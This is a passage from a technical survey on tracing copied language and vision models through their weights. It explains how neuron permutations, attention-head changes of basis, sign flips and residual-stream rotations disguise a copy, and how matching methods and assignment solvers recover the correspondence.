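Duplicate neurons remain hard to match even in lightly altered copies. Fine-tuning may separate two identical neurons, but the reference still has two equal rows, so only the outgoing weights can distinguish them. Neurons whose weights have shrunk almost to zero are also hard to match, because a small perturbation can completely change their direction. Dividing each row by its length makes this worse by giving these meaningless directions as much influence as the others. It is better to report such neurons separately than to count them as failures of the matching.

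#### Quantization and pruning

How far an alteration lowers the true cosine can be calculated for normally distributed weights.

| Alteration | Cosine with the original row |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 levels (4 bits) | 0.99 |
| Deleting the smallest 50% of weights | 0.96 |
| Keeping only the sign of each weight | 0.80 |
| Deleting the smallest 90% of weights | 0.66 |
| Deleting a random 90% of weights | 0.32 |
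| Deleting a random 99% of weights | 0.10 |

The 16 levels are evenly spaced and cover four standard deviations on either side of zero. Random rows in a layer the size of Llama 2-7B's would need a cosine of about 0.095 to be matched, so even the last line is just above the limit. With an effective dimension of 400, the limit is 0.31, and deleting 90% of the weights at random is already borderline. Ordinary quantization doesn't prevent matching in either case. A model that has lost 99% of its weights at random would hardly work without retraining, and retraining lowers the cosines further.

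Deleting whole neurons may leave the remaining ones unchanged, but the reference then has extra neurons. When equal layers are matched one to one, an error must involve at least two neurons, whereas with extra neurons in the reference, a single neuron can be wrongly matched to an unused one. Dai and colleagues calculated that if the reference has twice as many neurons as the suspect, perfect recovery by linear assignment requires mutual information of $4\ln n$ instead of $2\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons left in the suspect. Linear assignment then has no advantage over choosing the best match for each neuron separately. If pruning reduces 11,008 neurons to 5,504, the required cosine for random rows rises from 0.092 to 0.130.

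That increase is small, which is consistent with inspectors having traced pruned Llama models to their source. Pruning is a bigger obstacle when it also removes input channels, because the inspector must then work out which columns to compare.

#### Long retraining

Further training can continue indefinitely, so in principle it can erase any resemblance between the copy and the original. The 2026 results provide little evidence about this because the fine-tuning was brief. The language models of Liu and colleagues were fine-tuned for about 6,300 steps, and the first vision transformer for 3,910.

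Guo and colleagues also tested a defence that deliberately pushes the attention layers' weights away from the public model during fine-tuning. They left the MLPs alone, arguing that cosine similarity ignores scale, so a greater distance would not hide the neurons. That is true if only the length of a neuron's weight vector changes, but a change in direction lowers the cosine. The change would have to be large to hide the neuron, however. The defence aims for a distance of 5% of the size of the original weights, and a perpendicular change of that size would leave a neuron's cosine at 0.999.

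The best evidence on long retraining is still the link that Zhu and colleagues found between Llemma and Llama 2, but nobody had shuffled the neurons in that case. Weak similarities added up over millions of weights can be enough to link two whole models. Recovering a permutation is harder because each neuron's row of weights has to be distinguishable from thousands of others.

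## Matching attention heads

MLP neurons account for about two thirds of the weights in each block of BERT or Llama 2-7B. Most of the rest are in attention layers, where someone disguising a copied model can do more than reorder neurons.

### Heads and their order

An attention layer lets each token of a text take in information from other tokens. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the tokens' vectors, with $d$ numbers each. The layer has $h$ heads that work side by side, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_{Q,i}$ and key matrix $W_{K,i}$ of head $i$ turn every token into two shorter lists of $d_h$ numbers, called channels. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' values, which come from the value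 matrix $W_{V,i}$. The output matrix $W_{O,i}$ turns the average back into $d$ numbers. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the whole layer as

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}(XW_{K,i})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}.$$

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so their order does not affect the result. Reordering the heads means moving each head's query, key, value and output matrices together. Model files usually store the heads side by side in larger matrices. In BERT-base, for example, the query matrix has 768 columns, in 12 blocks of 64, and reordering the heads moves whole blocks.

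### Why single channels cannot move freely

Each head computes its scores from all of its own channels together, so matching those 768 columns individually, like neurons in an MLP, can move channels between heads. If a channel moves to another head, the scores of both heads change, and nothing later in the network can undo this. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, call this mixing of channels across heads "head contamination".

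The matching therefore first pairs whole heads and then matches channels within each pair. If the same reordering applies to all four matrices, a BERT layer has about $10^{1884}$ orderings of its channels, of which about $10^{1078}$ keep the heads intact. A method that ignores the heads will almost certainly return an ordering that breaks the model.

Rinaldi and colleagues saw this happen with two small image transformers trained separately. After Git Re-Basin or an optimal transport method reordered one of them, its loss was high even before any averaging, whereas a valid reordering would have left the loss unchanged. The researchers suspect that the way the two methods handle residual connections also contributed.

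### What stays fixed inside a head

Within a head, reordering channels is only one of many possible disguises. No activation function separates the queries from the keys, so for any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$,

$$(W_QM)(W_KM^{-\top})^\top = W_QMM^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top.$$

The values and outputs have the same freedom, with a second invertible matrix $N$:

$$(W_VN)(N^{-1}W_O) = W_VW_O.$$

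These are changes of basis, which replace each channel with a mixture of the head's channels. With random $M$ and $N$, all four matrices can look unrelated to the originals, yet the head computes the same function because the query–key product $W_QW_K^\top$ and the value–output product $W_VW_O$ do not change.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts how many numbers can be chosen freely in each head without changing what the layer computes. There are $d_h^2$ for the queries and keys, and another $d_h^2$ for the values and outputs. With the usual head size of $d/h$, the total across heads is $1/(2h)$ of the number of weights in the layer, or about 4% for BERT, but varying these numbers can still change every entry of the weight matrices.

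Two attention layers that compute the same function normally differ only in head order and changes of basis. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that this is true, and that the layers have the same number of heads, if all their matrices have full rank and the heads within each layer all have different query–key products.

A copier can get around the theorem by violating its conditions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) points out that one head can be split into two that each keep its query–key product, if their value–output products add up to the original's. Training is very unlikely to produce two identical query–key products, so finding a pair would itself suggest tampering.

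Morrow shows that a key bias adds the same number to all of a token's scores. This leaves the token's softmax weights unchanged, so in a model without rotary position encoding, a copier can set the key biases to anything, and the inspector should leave them out of the comparison. Query biases do affect the softmax weights. The inspector can compare them through the product $b_QW_K^\top$, which no change of basis affects.

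### Pairing heads by their products

Since the products are the same in every basis, Theus and colleagues use them to compare heads, and Li and Shen follow them. The cost of pairing head $i$ of the reference model A with head $j$ of the suspect B is

$$C_{ij} = \big\lVert W_{Q,i}^A(W_{K,i}^A)^\top - W_{Q,j}^B(W_{K,j}^B)^\top\big\rVert_F^2 + \big\lVert W_{V,i}^AW_{O,i}^A - W_{V,j}^BW_{O,j}^B\big\rVert_F^2.$$

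The formula assumes that both models use the same coordinates for $X$, so both studies first estimate a rotation of the residual stream that makes this roughly true. An assignment solver then finds the pairing of heads whose table entries have the smallest sum. The table has one row per head, so it is only 12 × 12 for BERT and 32 × 32 for Llama 2-7B.

Each product has $d^2$ entries, almost 17 million in Llama 2-7B, but the inspector need not compute them all. As in weight matching, only the inner product of the two matrices matters for the pairing, and it equals

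$$\big\langle (W_{Q,i}^A)^\top W_{Q,j}^B,\; (W_{K,i}^A)^\top W_{K,j}^B\big\rangle_F.$$

Both matrices in this expression are only $d_h \times d_h$, or 128 × 128 in Llama 2-7B. The same rearrangement works for values and outputs.

#### A two-head example

Take a layer with two heads, two numbers per token and two channels per head. Both heads have the same value and output matrices, so only the queries and keys can tell them apart. Let $I$ be the identity matrix and let

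$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which rotates a vector by 90°. Someone has copied the layer and changed the basis of each head, using $M = J$ for the first and $M = J^\top$ for the second.

| Head | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_QW_K^\top$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | $I$ | $I$ | $I$ |
| Reference 2 | $J$ | $I$ | $J$ |
| Suspect 1 | $J$ | $J$ | $I$ |
| Suspect 2 | $I$ | $J^\top$ | $J$ |

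The right pairing is 1 with 1 and 2 with 2. The total squared distances are as follows.

| What the inspector compares | Right pairing | Crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw query and key matrices | 16 | 8 |
| Query–key products | 0 | 8 |

The crossed pairing has the lower total distance when the raw matrices are compared, because reference 1 and suspect 2 happen to have the same query matrix, as do reference 2 and suspect 1. Reordering the two channels within each head cannot lower either pairing's total. When the products are compared instead, the correct pairing has a distance of zero and is the better match.

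#### Other ways to compare heads

Rinaldi and colleagues compare the singular values of the query, key and value matrices. Reordering or rotating a head's channels leaves these values unchanged, but other changes of basis alter them. For instance, doubling a head's queries and halving its keys doubles the query matrix's singular values and halves the key matrix's, even though the head still computes the same function. Different heads can also have the same singular values. In the two-head example every singular value is 1, so comparing them does not distinguish between the two pairings.

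The method did well at its intended use, transferring fine-tuning from one pre-trained image model to another. On satellite photographs, it raised the new model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points. Keeping the heads in their original order raised it by 2.2 points, and choosing the heads whose channels matched best raised it by 1.3. However, the two models had been pre-trained separately, so there was no true head order to recover.

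Tran and colleagues tested five distances for pairing heads. Squared distance, absolute distance, cosine and correlation gave nearly the same results throughout. When they matched all the attention layers on ImageNet, the merged model reached about 71% accuracy with those four distances but only 39% with the fifth, a spectral distance. On one of their two text collections, using the spectral distance instead made no difference.

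#### Undoing the change of basis

Once the heads are paired, the inspector can compare their products directly. To compare the weight files themselves, the inspector must find $M$ and $N$ for each head. For an exact copy, $M$ solves the linear equations $W_Q^B = W_Q^AM$, and $N$ can be found the same way from the value matrices.

With an altered copy, no $M$ fits perfectly, so Tran and colleagues look for the one that brings the query and key matrices closest together. They start from the best rotation or reflection and improve it by gradient descent. They tried this on small image and text classifiers in which they had retrained only the first attention layer from new random weights. Pairing the heads alone left 62–91% of the loss barrier. Adding the rotation or reflection reduced this to 10–16%, and gradient descent reduced it further to 7–12%.

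Rotations and reflections achieved most of the alignment here, but they may not do so for a disguised copy of a model. Someone disguising a copy can choose an $M$ that stretches some channels and shrinks others, which a rotation can't undo.

### Position encodings and shared keys

Older transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 represent token order by adding a position vector to each token before the first layer. This changes an attention layer's inputs but none of its symmetries, so the matching stays the same.

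Most recent language models use rotary encoding, which groups the query and key channels into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between two tokens then contains $W_QRW_K^\top$, where the rotation $R$ depends on the distance between them. A change of basis cancels out only if it commutes with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of channels. The change of basis for each head's queries and keys therefore has $d_h$ free numbers instead of $d_h^2$. The values and outputs still allow any invertible change of basis.

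Whole heads can still be reordered, and the query–key product still identifies an exact copy. But query and key channels can no longer be reordered within a head, because rotary position embeddings rotate each pair of channels at its own speed. Reordering them is harmless in BERT but would damage a Llama model. The restriction also makes the final alignment easier, since the inspector can solve a small separate problem for each pair. Key biases now need to be compared too, because their effect on the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

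In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 2-70B, for example, has 64 query heads in 8 groups. Morrow shows that all the query heads in a group must use the same change of basis for their queries, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes the same restriction for rotations of the values. Llama 2-70B also uses rotary encoding, which further restricts the change of basis. By Morrow's count, the two restrictions together reduce the free parameters in the changes of basis for a layer's queries and keys from 1,048,576 to 1,024.

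Grouping also limits how the heads can be reordered. Whole groups can swap places, and query heads can swap places within their group, but a query head cannot join another group without its keys and values. This leaves about $10^{41}$ orderings of the 64 heads instead of $10^{89}$. To keep the groups intact, the inspector can solve an 8 × 8 assignment problem for every pair of groups, one from each network. The resulting totals then serve as scores in a final 8 × 8 problem that matches the groups.

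### What researchers have measured

#### Matching heads by activations in 2024

Verma and Elbayad (2024) developed an early version of two-level matching in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*. They ran both models on the same sentences and recorded each head's channels just before the output matrix. For BERT, correlating the two models' channels gave a 768 × 768 table, which they divided into 144 blocks of 64 × 64, one for each possible pair of heads. They solved an assignment problem in each block to find the best channel matching for that pair and its total correlation. They then paired the heads by solving a 12 × 12 assignment problem with these totals.

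They tested the method on five BERT models trained from different random starting weights, with the data in different orders. The table shows the average loss barrier over all ten pairs. They matched the MLP neurons in every case.

| Treatment of attention | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| No matching | 4.31 |
| Channels matched, heads in original order | 4.13 |
| Channels matched without regard to heads | 3.97 |
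| Heads and channels matched | 3.71 |

Two-level matching gave the lowest barrier, but it beat ignoring the heads by only about one standard error. Ignoring the heads gave a lower barrier than keeping them in order, even though ignoring them doesn't preserve the model's function, so the barrier is evidently a poor guide to whether the right heads have been paired. Even after matching, the average correlation between paired channels was no higher than 0.3.

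This method is also weak for tracing a copy because it compares single channels, which a change of basis mixes together. An inspector who prefers activations could record each head's attention weights, or its contribution to the sum after the output matrix, since neither depends on the basis.

#### Later tests of head order

Tran and colleagues checked their choice of head order against all the alternatives. They again used classifiers with a retrained first attention layer, but with four heads, which have only 24 possible orders. They aligned the channels for each order and ranked the orders by loss barrier. The order chosen by their method had an average rank between 2.2 and 4.7, depending on the task and position encoding, compared with about 12 for a random choice. (Some of their ranks for accuracy are below 1, so the ranking probably starts at 0.) Its barrier was above the lowest by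 only 2% to 5% of the gap between the best order and no matching.

The method therefore picked a good order, though often not the best one. But the retrained layers were independent, so no head had a true counterpart.

Theus and colleagues found that the head order from weight matching stayed essentially unchanged when they then optimized the merged model's loss. Li and Shen report that no head's match changed in their larger models. These results are weak evidence that weight matching found the right order, because both searches started from its solution. Li and Shen also describe permutations as hard to optimize in their setting.

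None of these studies hid a known head order and then counted how many heads a method put back in place. Liu and colleagues came closest with their attack on ArrowCloak, which also covered attention matrices. However, they reported recovery rates for single vectors rather than heads, and ArrowCloak did not apply a general change of basis within each head.

#### What to expect for a copied model

In principle, heads should be easier to recover than neurons, because each one has far more weights to compare. For random weights, the cosine between the query–key products of two unrelated heads has a standard deviation of about $1/d$, compared with $1/\sqrt{d}$ for two neurons' incoming weights. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the cosine between the old and new versions of both the query and key matrices to $c$. The cosine between the products is then about $c^2$. By the same reasoning as for neurons,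 pairing all $h$ heads correctly requires

$$c^2 > \frac{\sqrt{4\ln h}}{d}.$$

For the 32 heads of a Llama 2-7B layer, $c$ has to be above 0.03, compared with 0.095 for the layer's MLP neurons. If the weights have an effective dimension of only 400, these limits rise to 0.10 and 0.31. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves cosines far above all four values. As with neurons, the margin shrinks when several heads in a layer do nearly the same thing.

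## The residual stream and the cost of matching in wide transformers

Comparing attention heads by their products, or MLP neurons by their incoming weights, works only if the channels of the residual stream are in the same order in both models. Someone disguising a copy can reorder these channels too, but must then apply the new order throughout the model.

### One order for every block

As before, let the rows of $X$ be the tokens' vectors. Each block reads the stream, computes an update and adds it to the stream:

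$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(X_\ell)).$$

The normalization step, Norm, scales each token's vector to a standard size. The block then adds channel 7 of its update to channel 7 of the stream. If a copier moves channel 7 to position 12, every block has to read it from position 12 and write its updates there, or the sum would mix unrelated channels. The blocks, the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix at the end must therefore all share one permutation $P$.

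The hidden neurons of a block's MLP, also called its feed-forward layer, are free of this constraint because no other part of the model reads them. Each feed-forward layer can therefore have its own permutation $P_\ell$. If $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes to it, the disguised matrices are

$$W_{\text{in}}' = P^\top W_{\text{in}}P_\ell, \qquad W_{\text{out}}' = P_\ell^\top W_{\text{out}}P.$$

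Llama 2-7B has one permutation of 4,096 residual channels and 32 separate permutations of 11,008 neurons, apart from the orders of its heads.

*SELF* (2025), which presents a method for identifying language models from their weights, tests such a disguise by reordering the channels of the embeddings, the output matrix and every normalization layer together. This changed the model's raw scores for the next token by 0.00008, about as much as rounding would.

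Llama's feed-forward layers are gated. As Zhu and colleagues describe them, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up. The neuron applies a nonlinear function to the gate sum and multiplies the result by the up sum. Reordering the neurons moves both sets along with each neuron's outgoing weights.

Li and Shen note that gating also allows someone to disguise a neuron by multiplying its up weights by any nonzero number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing its output. A negative number flips the signs of both sets of weights, so their cosine similarity with the original weights becomes −1. The gate weights don't allow this because their sum goes through the nonlinear function, so they are the safest weights to compare if the inspector suspects tampering.

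### Reading the order from the embeddings

The embedding matrix has a row for each token and a column for each residual channel. The inspector knows which token each row belongs to from the model's tokenizer. Even if someone has reordered or partly replaced the vocabulary, the inspector can match the shared tokens by their text. Only the order of the columns is then unknown, as in the first hidden layer of an MLP.

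Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, work through a suspect model in this order:

1. Match the residual channels by comparing the embedding matrices.
2. If the models have different numbers of layers, find out which layers correspond.
3. Match the attention layers.
4. Match the neurons of each feed-forward layer.

The second step compares the value matrices of every layer in one model with those of every layer in the other. This comparison found that the 16 layers of Llama 3.2-1B derive from layers 0 to 5, then every third layer from 8 to 29, then layers 30 and 31 of Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The smaller model also has half as many residual channels. The embeddings showed which channels Meta had kept, so the inspector can tell which columns to compare even after this kind of pruning.

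Once the residual order is known, matching the neurons in each feed-forward layer is a separate linear assignment problem, like matching the first hidden layer of a plain MLP. The inspector can solve all 32 problems in parallel.

The residual channels should be easier to match than the neurons because each channel has 32,000 embedding weights to compare, one for each token in Llama 2's vocabulary. By the earlier estimate for random weights, matching all 4,096 channels correctly requires a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 between true partners, compared with 0.095 for the neurons. Real embeddings are far from random, so the required similarity will be higher in practice.

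#### Allowing for flipped signs

Flipping the sign of a residual channel throughout the model also leaves the model's function unchanged. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (*AWM*, 2025) allow for this by matching the columns on the absolute values of their cosine similarities. After solving the assignment problem, they take each channel's sign from the sign of the matched pair's cosine similarity.

Suppose that a reference model's two channels, measured on three tokens, give the columns (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Swapping the channels and flipping the sign of the original second one gives (0, −1, −3) and (1, 2, 0). The cosines between the original and new columns are as follows.

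| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | −0.28 | 1 |
| Reference 2 | −1 | 0.28 |

The ordinary scores add up to zero for both pairings, so a solver could return either. With absolute values, the correct pairing scores 2 and the wrong one 0.57.

#### Retraining the embeddings

A copier might discard the embeddings and train new ones. Zhang and Goldstein tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 896 residual channels. They replaced its tokenizer, set all the new embeddings to zero and trained the whole model on about 12 billion tokens. They then counted how many channels their method correctly matched to the original's.

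| Training tokens | Channels matched correctly |
|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 110 of 896 |
| 3.28 billion | 828 of 896 |
| 4.82 billion | 896 of 896 |

The number rose because the other layers still read from the old channels. Each token's features had to be in those channels for the other layers to use them, so training restored the original order.

Further training also tends to preserve the order for a more general reason. Reordering or rotating the stream doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in those directions and simple gradient descent doesn't move the weights along them. The argument doesn't strictly cover Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, because Adam scales the step for each weight separately. But Zhang and Goldstein could still link models after trillions of tokens of further training with a version of Adam.

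### How an error spreads

A mistake in the order of the residual channels affects every layer. In Llama 2-7B, swapping two residual channels pairs about 3.3 million weights with the wrong counterparts, because two rows or columns are wrong in every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. Swapping two neurons in one feed-forward layer mismatches about 25,000 weights.

These errors also make the later steps harder. If a share $f$ of the channels is mismatched, those channels contribute almost nothing to the score of a true pair of neurons, so a cosine of $c$ falls to about $(1-f)c$. With 10% of the channels mismatched, a neuron and its exact copy have a cosine of about 0.9 instead of 1.

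By the earlier thresholds, the inspector could still match the neurons of an exact copy with only a tenth of the channels in the right place if the weights were random, or about a third if their effective dimension were 400. A fine-tuned copy needs more channels in the right place because its cosines start lower.

The inspector can then use the matched neurons to correct the order of the residual channels. In Llama 2-7B, each channel connects to about a million feed-forward weights across the 32 layers, far more than its 32,000 embedding weights. Matching the channels again with all of these weights should fix most of the remaining errors, provided the first attempt matched enough neurons correctly.

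Activation matching doesn't depend on the order of other layers, so an inspector with probe data can match the neurons first and use those matches to find the residual order. The inspector can also estimate the residual order starting from the embeddings. The two estimates are independent, so disagreement between them would point to an error.

### Rotated copies

Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating it before or after normalization gives the same result. Unlike the hidden neurons, the residual channels don't pass through an activation function one by one. A copier can therefore rotate the whole stream, as long as they adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate.

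RMSNorm can prevent a rotation because it usually multiplies each channel by its own learned gain, and a rotation would mix channels with different gains. Zeng and colleagues therefore list only reordering, sign flips and uniform scaling as changes that RMSNorm allows to the embeddings. But Li and Shen show how to move the gains into the next weight matrix, which makes any rotation possible. With LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the vector's mean, the copier must first remove the mean from everything the model writes to the stream, and can then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

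Ordinary-looking gains don't rule out a rotation. A model whose gains all equal 1 might look suspicious, but a copier can put in new gains after the rotation and divide the next matrix's weights by them.

A search limited to permutations fails on a rotated copy because each new channel is a mixture of old ones. Rotating two perpendicular channels of equal length by 45° gives each new channel an absolute cosine of about 0.71 with both old ones, so neither pairing is right. With 4,096 such channels and a random rotation, even the best match for a channel typically has an absolute cosine of only about 0.06. Matching the feed-forward neurons then fails too, because their incoming and outgoing weights are still in different coordinates in the two networks.

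The remedy is to fit a rotation before looking for a permutation. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the two embedding matrices, with rows for the same tokens. The rotation or reflection $O$ that brings $E_BO$ closest to $E_A$ is

$$O = UV^\top, \quad\text{where}\quad E_B^\top E_A = U\Sigma V^\top$$

is the singular value decomposition. If the copier only reordered the channels, $O$ is close to a permutation matrix, and an assignment solver can extract the permutation. Zhang and Goldstein do this, and keep the fitted rotation if no permutation fits it well.

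Fitting the rotation first also makes the matching more robust. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the embedding weights to the embeddings of Llama 3.2-3B. The cosine between old and new embeddings fell to 0.71, but the entries of $O$ for the matched channels still averaged 0.99 out of a possible 1. The noise reduced the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would give.

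A rotation is much more flexible than a permutation. A rotation of 4,096 channels has about 8.4 million free parameters, and the formula always returns a rotation, even for unrelated models. A good fit after rotating is therefore weaker evidence of copying than an equally good fit from a permutation alone.

### Memory and running time

The score table for one feed-forward layer of Llama 2-7B has 11,008 rows and 11,008 columns. At 32 bits per number, it takes about 485 MB, slightly less than the layer's own weights at the same precision. The inspector can process one layer at a time, so memory is not a serious obstacle.

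Filling in the table using the gate, up and outgoing weights takes about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications. This is ordinary matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do in about a second. An exact solver needs up to about $11{,}008^3$, or $1.3 \times 10^{12}$, steps to find the best pairing, and these steps are harder to run in parallel. At a billion steps per second, the worst case would take 22 minutes per layer and about 12 hours for all 32 layers.

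Zeng and colleagues report that their whole comparison of two models takes less than 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Their method solves an assignment problem for the residual channels but doesn't match feed-forward neurons. If a model with 4,096 channels also takes this long, then with cubic growth, matching a layer of 11,008 neurons would take under 10 minutes, and matching all 32 layers would take about 5 hours. The true times could be much lower, since the 30 seconds include work besides solving the assignment problem.

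Zhang and Goldstein say that matching feed-forward matrices with 14,000 to 20,000 rows takes a lot of computation, but they don't give times. Their method fits an orthogonal matrix to the neurons of each layer before solving the assignment problem. To save time, they suggest using only the up weights, which are vulnerable to sign flips. The orthogonal fit also isn't unique when a layer has more neurons than residual channels. Once the residual order is known, comparing the gate weights directly takes less computation and avoids both problems.

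#### Faster solvers

The inspector may not need a full solver. Zhang and Goldstein mention a shortcut, which is to pick the largest entry in each row and check whether any two picks share a column. If no two do, this semi-matching is already the best one-to-one pairing. This check will often be enough for a lightly altered copy with few near-duplicate neurons.

If some columns appear twice, the inspector can keep the undisputed pairs and solve a small assignment problem for the rest. With 200 neurons left over, that takes about 8 million steps. Like greedy matching, this method can miss the best total, because the best overall pairing may not include every undisputed pair.

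Auction algorithms, which Dimitri Bertsekas introduced in 1979, give every suspect neuron a price that starts at zero. They repeatedly pair an unmatched reference neuron with the suspect neuron that has the highest score minus price. If that suspect neuron already had a partner, the earlier partner becomes unmatched. The suspect neuron's price then rises by the gap between the highest and second-highest values of score minus price, plus a small amount $\varepsilon$. When all $n$ reference neurons have partners, the total score is within $n\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A graphics processor can handle many unmatched neurons at once, but a small $\varepsilon$ can require many rounds.

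A sparse solver considers only the most promising pairs. Keeping the 20 best candidates for each neuron reduces the table from 121 million scores to about 220,000. The inspector still has to compute every score, but can do so one strip of the table at a time and discard most of them. But a heavily altered neuron's true partner may not be among its 20 candidates.

The Sinkhorn method from earlier also suits a graphics processor, but the inspector then has to convert its soft matching into a permutation.

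| Method | Steps for one layer of 11,008 neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | up to $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ | Best total |
| Auction | depends on the scores and $\varepsilon$ | Within $n\varepsilon$ of the best total |
| Sparse exact solver, 20 candidates per neuron | up to about $4 \times 10^9$ | Best total among the pairs kept |
| Sinkhorn, 20 rounds | about $5 \times 10^9$ | Soft matching |
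| Largest entry in each row | about $1.2 \times 10^8$ | Best total if no column repeats |

These are rough step counts, not measured times, and a step takes longer in some methods than in others. Exact matching is still practical for a model of this size. Llama 2-70B has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, so each table takes up 3.3 GB and the total number of steps is about 44 times as high, and the faster methods start to matter.

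### Rotations and barriers in small transformers

Theus and colleagues tested how much rotations help when matching independent models. They trained vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. These models had only 256 residual channels and 512 neurons per feed-forward layer. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models with 512 channels.

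Their weight matching fits one rotation for the residual stream and then matches the heads and feed-forward neurons. Their learned alignment starts from that matching and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged models, which requires training data. The table shows the loss barriers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
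| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with a rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned alignment, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned alignment with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

When the residual stream could only be permuted, a substantial barrier remained even after learning, and plain weight matching also worked less well. On CIFAR-10, repeating the matching steps steadily lowered the barrier when the method could rotate the stream, until it levelled off after five rounds. With permutations alone, further rounds made no significant difference.

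Weight matching was still a useful starting point. On CIFAR-10, learned alignment that started from weight matching removed the barrier within one or two passes through the training data, while some barrier remained after 15 passes when it started with no matching. As with the head orders, gradient descent left the feed-forward permutations essentially unchanged and mostly adjusted the rotation.

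### Billion-parameter models

Li and Shen applied a similar approach to much larger models published by other developers. They compared pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet, and pairs of language models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their version of learned alignment adjusts both models instead of only one. It also learns the changes of basis within attention heads. It doesn't change the permutations produced by weight matching, because learning them was inefficient for large models.

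| Models | No matching | Weight matching | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 6.58 | 6.58 | 1.11 |
| ViT-B | 6.57 | 6.50 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone barely changed the barriers between the larger models and sometimes raised them, whereas it had removed most of the barrier between the small vision transformers. One possible reason is that the small models differed only in their random seeds, while the larger models in each pair also differed in their training data. In each Pythia pair, for example, one model was trained on a standard text collection and the other on a version without duplicates.

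Learned alignment reduced the perplexity of the average of the two Pythia-6.9B models from 558 to 15.7, compared with about 13 for the originals. Along the interpolation path between two ViT-L models that scored 86% and 83%, accuracy stayed above 69% with alignment but fell to about 0.1% without it. The OLMo models were harder to align. Their average had a perplexity of 52 after alignment, compared with about 11 for the originals.

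The extra learning took several hours to a day on one graphics processor for the smaller models, and about a day on four processors for the largest. Adjusting both models gave lower barriers than adjusting one. Li and Shen prove that adjusting one model can always achieve the same alignment, so the benefit must come from easier optimization.

The low barriers for language models probably overstate how well the models are aligned. Li and Shen trained the alignment on one part of WikiText and measured the barrier on another. For Pythia-6.9B, a mixture of 90% one model and 10% the other had a perplexity of 9.7, better than either original. Training had evidently adapted the mixtures to WikiText as well as aligning the models.

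Results on other tasks were less favourable. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B answered 84% correctly, while the average of the two models answered 36% correctly before matching and 64% after learned alignment. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do something, the original scored 71% and the average scored 56% after alignment, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

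### Low barriers without recovered neurons

In the CIFAR experiments, the barrier fell to zero only when the method could rotate the residual stream. After a general rotation, each channel of one model corresponds to a mixture of channels in the other, so there is no pairing of channels whose recovery rate could be measured. Weight matching did pair the feed-forward neurons, but those pairs hardly changed while the barrier fell. A lower barrier is therefore not evidence that more neurons are correctly matched.

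Learned alignment can even be a disadvantage for an inspector. A fine-tuned copy should already have a low barrier with the original after a correct matching. Li and Shen's large models still had high barriers after weight matching, which would help to distinguish them from a copy. Learned alignment lowered some of those barriers to about 0.2, removing much of that difference.

Li and Shen don't say whether the two models in each Pythia pair started from the same random weights. If the models did, each neuron would have a true counterpart in the same position, and one could test recovery directly by counting how many of these counterparts weight matching found, even though the barrier stayed high.

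The best evidence on feed-forward neurons at this scale is still the recovery of the disguised Qwen2-7B. Guo and colleagues judged that recovery by the merged model's performance. Each feed-forward layer in Qwen2-7B has 18,944 neurons, so an exact solver could need about five times as many steps per layer as for Llama 2-7B. However, the residual channels were still in their original order.

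## What a match means between independently trained models

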